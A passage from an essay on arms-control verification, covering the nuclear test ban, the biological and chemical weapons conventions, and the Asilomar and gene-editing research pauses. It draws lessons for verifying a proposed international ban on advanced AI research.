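This did not matter much, because North Korea announced its tests and nobody had a better explanation. In the CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event* (2009), the seismologist Paul Richards dismissed the idea that the country had faked the 2009 test. A fake would have required detonating several thousand tons of ordinary explosives at once, and someone would have noticed the preparations. A government that tested secretly and denied it would leave more room for doubt.

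To resolve such doubts, the treaty allows an on-site inspection by up to 40 people. Gas concentrations are far higher above the explosion than at distant stations, and inspectors could find xenon there for up to 150 days. They could also look for argon-37, a gas that the monitoring network cannot measure. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so a suspected country could not block one alone, whereas either the United States or China could under MIRI's draft AI agreement. No inspections can take place yet because the treaty has not entered into force.

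### Explosions below 500 tons

The negotiators designed the monitoring network to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons of TNT. It now detects them down to about 500 tons, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty also bans smaller explosions, which the network cannot reliably detect.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. The monitoring network had measured North Korea's 2013 test at 4.9. If the two scales are comparable, the 2013 test shook the ground about 140 times as strongly.

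In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd first replied that the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart (Floyd, 2026). The events were too far below the 500-ton level for the data to show what had caused them.

Other evidence mostly counts against the accusation but does not disprove it. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the two events happened well over 100 kilometers from the test site. The Washington think tank CSIS searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur that day (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). China denies the test, and its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement in China's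 defense (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026).

The United States answers that China muffled the explosion in an underground chamber, a method that Latter described in 1959. If a chamber cut the signal tenfold, a 5,000-ton explosion would look like a 500-ton one. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at spotting such tests. Its announcement, NNSA (2026), presents the Chinese test as an established fact.

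An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the matter. By late November of that year, any xenon at the site would have decayed too far to detect, and the United States made its accusation more than five years later.

It is unclear how much a country would gain by cheating with such small tests. They can improve its knowledge of how a bomb's first stage behaves, but it would probably need larger explosions before it trusted a new hydrogen bomb. If so, the gap in monitoring is militarily tolerable. The political damage is greater, because the United States has used suspicions of cheating to threaten tests of its own.

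### A treaty that never took effect

The CTBT's legal position has been weak from the start. Its negotiators in Geneva needed a consensus but could not reach one, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. These are the countries that had nuclear reactors during the negotiations.

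The CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) lists nine countries that must still ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Any one of the nine could keep the treaty out of force forever, even though 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it.

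The list had nine names in 2009 as well. Indonesia has ratified since then, but in November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that withdrew Russia's ratification. His government said it was copying the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running. In September 2025 it refused to attend the conference on bringing the treaty into force (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry statement on the reasons for Russia's refusal to participate*, 2025).

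The nuclear powers therefore refrain from testing today under a voluntary moratorium. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. At the end of October 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses why nobody could tell what the order meant. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, conducts nuclear weapons tests, including many kinds that are non-explosive, and Trump might have meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear this up.

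Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny, Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Russian government blames Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), American policy has now put the voluntary moratorium itself in doubt.

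No country has carried out the threat. In October 2026 Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly violating the ban (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The last announced test was North Korea's in September 2017. APLN's *From Trinity to Today* (2025) calculated that the world would set a record for the longest period without a test since 1945 if it got past January 14, 2026, without one. It did, unless the American accusation against China is true.

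But the arrangements around the moratorium have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Brussels Times also reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) that the test ban's monitoring has financial problems.

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty. Arms control groups proposed this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. There are now signs of interest. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits could partly replace the inspections that the treaty has never been able to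 provide.

### How weapons research continued without explosions

Weapons scientists tested underground after the 1963 treaty, then turned to supercomputer simulations and smaller, subcritical experiments after 1996. They check the simulations against data from old tests. In subcritical experiments, they blast plutonium with chemical explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Kimball notes that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty place the limit of the ban at that point, so these experiments are legal.

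Substitutes for nuclear tests are still improving. In New Mexico, a start-up is building a fusion plant that would expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by nuclear-news, says the developers expect the plant to open by the end of the decade. Such facilities help scientists check that old weapons still work and that new designs will have the desired effect. Checking new designs is close to what the treaty's preamble was meant to prevent.

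Subcritical experiments also make the ban harder to check. They take place in tunnels at the old test sites, and from outside they look much like preparations for a tiny illegal explosion. This resemblance probably causes some of the mistrust about Lop Nur and the Russian and American test sites.

The substitutes do not fully replace tests, and they favor countries that tested heavily before the ban. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear explosions and has the most data to check its simulations against. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The country that was furthest ahead has therefore given up fairly little under the ban. This may partly explain the ban's success, since the nuclear powers stopped testing when they had the least to lose.

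A ban on AI research steps might similarly appeal to whichever country was ahead when it began, and be harder for the others to accept. AI researchers would probably find substitutes too, such as running small experiments or getting more out of existing models.

### Why AI experiments are harder to detect

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion whatever its makers do, because it releases its energy in a fraction of a second and the shock wave crosses borders. A training experiment on a few chips sends no comparable signal, even if it uses as much energy in total, because it releases that energy slowly as heat. Sixteen H100 chips would use as much energy in a little over three years as a 500-ton explosion releases.

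Work that escapes detection is also worth more in AI than in nuclear testing. A nuclear test too small for the monitoring network to detect probably teaches designers only a limited amount. In AI, about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed only computing clusters too small to find reliably.

A large training run is a better match for a nuclear test, because it needs a data center big enough for intelligence services to find. However, finding the data center does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. The building releases nothing comparable to the radioactive xenon that can confirm an underground explosion was nuclear.

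The CTBT bans nuclear explosions for civilian as well as military use, so inspectors also don't have to judge what an explosion was for. They would have to judge the purpose of each project under MIRI's draft AI agreement, because it makes exceptions for some applications. A flat ban on all training above a certain size would be closer to the test ban and easier to check.

Small AI experiments give off little that can be detected from afar, so most accusations under an AI treaty would probably resemble the one about Lop Nur. One government would have secret intelligence, the other would deny everything, and no international body would have the data to decide between them. Such disputes are the exception under the test ban, whose monitoring network covers every explosion large enough to matter most. AI inspectors would have to rely on access to laboratories and on people willing to talk, the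 kind of verification the superpowers could not agree on in 1963.

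## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections in 1972, when they and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. The treaty bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while expanding the largest biological weapons program in history, and more than 17 years passed before a defector gave other governments convincing evidence of it.

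### A ban defined by purpose

Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The ban applies only to types and quantities of germs and toxins that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification, as the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it may not use the same equipment to grow them for a bomb. A very large quantity would be suspicious, but the treaty sets no numerical limit.

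This rule does not go out of date. It covers weapons made by genetic engineering, which barely existed in 1972. But violations would be hard to inspect for, because inspectors would have to establish what somebody intended. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson (2025) notes that the fermenters that make medicines, dairy products and alcohol can also make biological weapons. The buildings look ordinary from above, and telling peaceful from military work is not much easier from inside.

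The treaty also leaves out research. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's original draft would have banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site checks, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions while negotiating the final text. The ban therefore begins at development, and the treaty doesn't define where research ends and development begins. A military laboratory that studies how a germ might be used in an attack can claim, often truthfully, that it is preparing a defense.

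### Signing the ban and expanding the program

The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969 and soon destroyed its stocks. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the program, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov saw that the military would pay for modern genetics if it promised new weapons. Another reason Zilinskas gives is that the leaders were confident they could keep the program secret.

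Another reason was distrust. The KGB told scientists in the program that the United States was still making biological weapons. When Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, they complained that the visit was superficial. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army had also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program, though Leitenberg found no sign that these reports influenced the Soviet decision.

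Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over. The Soviet decision seems to have been an attempt to gain an advantage over a rival that had disarmed, and better proof of American compliance would probably not have prevented it. If Soviet leaders had believed the reports, this would instead be a stag hunt that failed because one side could not tell that the other had stopped.

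The program had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the factories were on standby to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Smithson puts the staff at about 65,000, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a figure of about 70,000 from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat. Both figures are approximate because they rely heavily on Alibek, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject his account of a missile for delivering germs.

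Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, ran about half the program, and many of its sites also made ordinary medical or veterinary products. Its institutes used layers of cover stories, according to CISSM (2013), a presentation of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's findings. The first was that an institute did civilian work, and the second was that it was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Others could guess, and one senior scientist thought the truth was obvious to any adult.

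### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, after someone failed to replace a ventilation filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak, which killed 68 people according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

American intelligence used reports from Soviet informants to piece together a different account. The most important informant was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims and knew that the symptoms did not fit foodborne infection. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that the State Department announced "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation in early 1980.

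The US government was less united in private. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret report the State Department has since published, an intelligence committee on weapons found a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but did not think there was adequate evidence of current production.

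This disagreement shows how much an accuser must prove when a ban depends on purpose. Proof that anthrax had escaped would not have been enough, because the treaty allows armies to keep anthrax for vaccine work. The committee also had to rule out a badly run vaccine program, and it did so by judging that no such program could explain what had happened.

The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the outbreak with Moscow six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. The treaty allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

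Scientists could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. These findings established, 15 years after the accident, that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

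### What the defectors revealed

Western governments knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the program as "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

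In the spring of 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted the Soviet government about its biological weapons program, hoping to settle the matter. Biopreparat helped write the Soviet denial. CISSM recounts that when Alibek brought it to the foreign ministry, the deputy foreign minister said he knew that none of it was true. American and British leaders and officials raised the program as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it.

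President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to the program in 1992, under American pressure. Alibek defected that autumn, after the program had been exposed, but he brought a much fuller picture of it. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities.

The treaty took effect in March 1975, so the program had violated it for 14 and a half years when Pasechnik defected and for nearly 17 when Yeltsin admitted it. During that time, satellites, intercepted messages and even a fatal accident had produced suspicion but no proof.

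This weakens the hope that informants will expose a secret AI project. The earlier illustration assumed that each member had a 1% chance per year of revealing it. If the share of Soviet staff who officially knew the program's purpose was the same everywhere as at Vector, there were about 460 of them. One senior defector in 14 and a half years then implies a chance of about 0.015% per person per year. At that rate, a team of 287 would have a 4% chance of exposure each year, compared with 94% under the earlier assumption.

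Vector may not have been typical, and many people without the clearance must have suspected the truth. The Soviet Union was also an extreme case. Smithson describes scientists living in closed cities under constant surveillance, with only a trusted handful allowed abroad. AI researchers in most countries can travel, and an AI treaty could offer them rewards and asylum. But a government hiding an AI project could copy the Soviet precautions, including the cover stories. It could tell most staff they were working on a permitted medical model, or on defenses against a rival's illegal AI.

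### Why the visits to Russia stopped

American and British experts first visited Soviet sites in 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they saw. In September 1992, after another defection, the United States and Britain got Russia to sign a trilateral statement promising access to biological sites, including defense ministry sites. Later visits confirmed what the two governments had believed about the program.

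The visitors did not get into the main military laboratories. The agreement was reciprocal, so Russia could make its own demands, and its negotiators used two to block progress. They insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before any visit to a military site, and they asked for access to the US Army's and Navy's medical research laboratories, including some overseas. The talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials now deny that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program.

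Yeltsin had ordered the program closed in April 1992 and promised to dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts. Soviet military officials, including these officers, had habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. A head of government who signs an AI treaty in good faith might likewise not know what the country's own military laboratories are doing.

The West had more success with the civilian sites. American and European aid programs paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to peaceful work, which let outsiders see that the conversion was real. The institutes badly needed funds after the Soviet collapse, so the same approach might not work with a rich country.

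### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the convention began studying verification in 1991 and negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. The final draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it.

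The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and business secrets at risk. A cheating government would leave its secret laboratory off the list, so inspectors would spend their time at honest vaccine plants and drug companies. There they might learn how a company made a valuable drug, or where an army's defenses against germs were weak. A violator that passed its inspections could also cite them as proof of innocence.

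Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. By the formula given earlier, if inspections raised the chance of catching a violator in time from 5% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall from 19 times the value of the prize to four times. This helps only if there is a penalty, but the convention specifies none, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any proposed there.

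The Soviet records support both sides. According to CISSM, the Politburo was discussing the germ program by November 1986 because it expected the planned chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons. So even the prospect of inspections had some effect on a government that had been cheating for years. But the military kept delaying the work, which apparently began only in late 1989, and advanced research continued throughout. Soviet leaders evidently thought they could hide research more easily than stockpiles. A ban on AI research steps would target the kind of activity that the Soviet government felt safe continuing.

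Smithson points to Iraq as proof that biological inspections can work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a weapons program hidden among ordinary biological facilities and forced Iraq to admit making germ weapons. But the inspectors had unusual advantages. Iraq had lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and the Security Council had given them powers that no treaty provides. Even so, Iraq admitted to filling weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected in August 1995.

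The American objection is strongest for small laboratories, which inspectors could easily miss, and less convincing for a program like the Soviet one. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters that each held 20,000 liters and stood four stories high. Such a plant would have been hard to explain to inspectors who visited regularly, so the protocol would probably have made it harder to prepare for large-scale germ warfare, even if it did little about research.

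### Another attempt in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. Most delegations broadly support its draft report, but Iran and Russia have objected, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

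By the end of August the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. They have five working days to settle the rest, at the final session on December 7–11. The agreed paragraphs will have no effect unless the group accepts the whole report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

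Adopting the draft would not bring inspectors either. It would create one body to advise on science, another to promote international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. The members' next two full review conferences are in 2027 and 2032. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that rapid strengthening is unlikely, and that when the opportunity comes, the convention will need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons.

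The convention's members have no accepted way to settle accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of illegal biological work and called a formal consultation, then said their answers left its questions open (*Biological Weapons Convention*, Georgetown Journal of International Affairs). Russia took the complaint to the Security Council, which voted down its proposal for an investigation. Most governments found the accusations baseless, but there was no inspectorate to refute them with independent evidence.

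### Chemical weapons inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also defines its ban by purpose, but it adds lists of dangerous chemicals and sets quantities above which countries must declare them. For the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted uses such as medical and protective research. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can therefore compare a factory's records and equipment with its declaration without guessing at anyone's motives. They have carried out thousands of routine inspections and confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared.

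Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only what a country has declared. The treaty provides challenge inspections for anything else. Its rules favor the accuser, because the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused one another of cheating. One likely reason is the risk that inspectors would find nothing. The host may wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and may cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. A small laboratory could be clean by then. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would have revealed what its spies knew, and the accused could claim that the inspectors had cleared it.

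A country that demands entry to a rival's military base may also soon face a similar demand in retaliation, and a failed inspection could damage the only legal tool available for a more serious case. The longer members go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem.

Governments have usually had less confrontational options. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW to analyze samples from England rather than inspect a Russian laboratory. The OPCW also sent fact-finding missions to Syria after reported attacks there, and its investigators later concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. These methods depend on victims and chemical traces, so they can show that someone used a weapon but are much less useful for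 finding one still in development.

An AI agreement could make challenge inspections seem less like accusations by requiring a few every year from the start. If each power had to inspect, say, five sites of its choice in the other's territory, requests would be routine, and nobody would be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing.

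## Pauses by biologists: recombinant DNA, heritable gene editing and mirror life

The treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons are meant to be permanent, whereas a ban on research toward ASI would last until someone had shown that the work was safe. The closest precedents for such a conditional ban come from biologists, who since the 1970s have held back from joining the DNA of different species, from changing the genes that children inherit, and most recently from building organisms out of mirror-image molecules.

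### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In the early 1970s researchers in California worked out how to cut DNA with an enzyme, splice the pieces and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The bacteria were usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first to pause. His student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching Mertz in a summer course, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn.

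Berg's laboratory stopped alone and lost its lead to others. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer went ahead with less alarming material and in 1973 got bacteria to copy spliced DNA. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria, and Berg learned of it only afterward.

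In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had few data and that the danger they were worried about had not been demonstrated.

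They also set the pause to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. If scientists could stop the spread, research could resume before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

### How the pause ended

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg drew up the final invitation list, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), an account by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Nearly all the guests were molecular biologists, so most of the people judging the danger wanted to do the experiments.

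Few of the scientists knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about their liability for accidents and warned that the government would want a say. According to Fredrickson, the warnings made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

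On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the full set of recommendations. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions.

After seven months of the pause, scientists had learned almost nothing about the hazards. Berg and Singer (1995) concede in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that there were few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment. The conference relied instead on containment, the second half of the condition for lifting the pause.

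The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matches four levels of precaution to the estimated risk of an experiment. The precautions range from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that the participants worked on during the meeting. The participants continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

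An NIH committee adopted the recommendations as interim rules the next day, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required some experiments to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### How quickly the rules were relaxed

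The guidelines were strict for about two and a half years. The source for the later changes in the table is *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress.

| Date | Change to the NIH rules |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempts many experiments and lowers containment for others |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies |
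| November 1980 | Lower containment for more kinds of host cell |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Within about five years, the rules no longer covered most of the research. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, wanted to go further and make the rules voluntary, but the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained binding.

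The evidence for relaxing the rules was fairly good. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written around 1979, NIH director Fredrickson regretted that the people who drafted the rules had not consulted such specialists earlier. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium carrying a natural animal gene would probably not make the animal's protein. By then, laboratories had done many experiments without any known harm.

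Some scientists still objected. In a few NIH-funded tests, weakened bacteria had survived in people longer than expected. But 20 years later, Berg and Singer wrote that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health.

Much of this reassurance came from doing the research. Fredrickson notes that scientists had to get their answers from the same experiments they considered potentially hazardous. Containment let researchers begin this work with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms and loosen the precautions as they learned more. If the 1974 letter had demanded proof of safety before any of the work resumed, the pause might have lasted much longer.

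### Who broke the rules, and what it cost them

The NIH rules were not law, and Congress never passed any of the bills that would have made them law. But NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded. Companies could legally ignore them, but most followed them.

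The best-known violation took place at the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977. A researcher racing to copy the insulin gene used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH had approved but not yet certified. He thought approval was enough. Yi reports that the scientists discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the bacteria until early March. The violation came to light when rumors reached the university administration.

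The laboratory eventually destroyed the bacteria. It then published a successful insulin experiment that it said used a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted this because the laboratory finished the work only three weeks after NIH had certified that plasmid. The penalty looks small for a violation in such a commercially important race.

Genentech, which won the race to make human insulin, legally avoided the strictest rules. Experiments with natural human DNA required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and Boyer, who had co-founded the company in 1976, didn't want to work in one. Genentech instead had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which those rules did not cover. This method was probably safer too, but a rule on AI research steps would create the same incentive to look for a technique just outside the definition.

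### What Asilomar says about restraint

The Asilomar conference is often cited as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. Berg and Singer write that the 1974 moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread unhappiness about it. Their account is not independent, since both helped organize the conference, and nobody inspected laboratories, but no violation seems to have come to light. At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up experiments he had already started.

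Biologists who complied lost little, however, because the wait was only seven months and their competitors were waiting too. The Asilomar agreements were also voluntary until NIH made them conditions for funding. By the spring of 1976, about a year after the conference, they were "losing their hold on the scientists", as Fredrickson put it, and this was one of his reasons for issuing the guidelines quickly.

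There was little money in the field at first, but that was changing. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Genentech received its first large investment, $100,000, in 1976. By 1977 several laboratories were competing to copy the insulin gene, and an observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that not knowing the NIH rules seemed "almost chic" among the young scientists.

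Another objection is that few governments considered the work decisive for their security. This is true, but the Soviet Union was an important exception. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that the secret Soviet weapons program had turned to recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference met. In his opening remarks there, Baltimore described the technology as possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that subject.

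Five Soviet scientists attended, and at the end their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The pause worked among scientists who published their results and wanted one another's respect, but it did not stop a superpower from using the same methods in secret.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) attributed the Asilomar conference's success partly to speed, because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before the opposing sides became entrenched. He expected a similar conference to fail on questions where people had money at stake or disagreed about ethics, including whether to change the genes that children inherit.

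### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the person who develops from it can pass on the change. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists would not consider it without indisputable medical benefit and an absolute assurance of complete safety. Nobody could do it reliably then. That changed after 2012 with CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise tool for cutting DNA.

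*Trust in Science* points out that biologists responded much as they had in the 1970s. They talked informally, published a call for restraint in a journal, and then held a conference. Baltimore chaired the conference, an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organizing committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

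The second condition made this pause harder to lift than the one on recombinant DNA. Experiments might eventually show that an edit is safe, but not that society agrees to it. The committee did not say how to measure agreement or who would decide that it had been reached.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited on his own judgment. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had a simple way to prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls had little to gain. He had also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew what the changes he had made instead would do.

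A journalist, not an inspector, discovered the project by finding the trial's documents in a Chinese medical registry, and He then went public. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public. People who knew about the violation were reluctant to report a colleague, even in a profession that overwhelmingly disapproved.

The university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited child had been born. China later amended its criminal law to forbid implanting edited embryos. Anyone thinking of doing the same now knows that they could lose their career and spend several years in prison, at least in a country that chooses to prosecute.

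In a March 2019 article in *Nature*, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on using heritable editing to make children. They proposed a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted internationally and established that its society broadly agreed. They preferred voluntary national commitments to a treaty. Governments never adopted the plan as a common rule.

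The restraint has nevertheless lasted, largely because of national laws. About 75 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though a few of them allow exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for clinical trials of this procedure, through a clause that it has to renew with the budget. By the end of 2025, nobody other than He Jiankui had announced the birth of an edited child.

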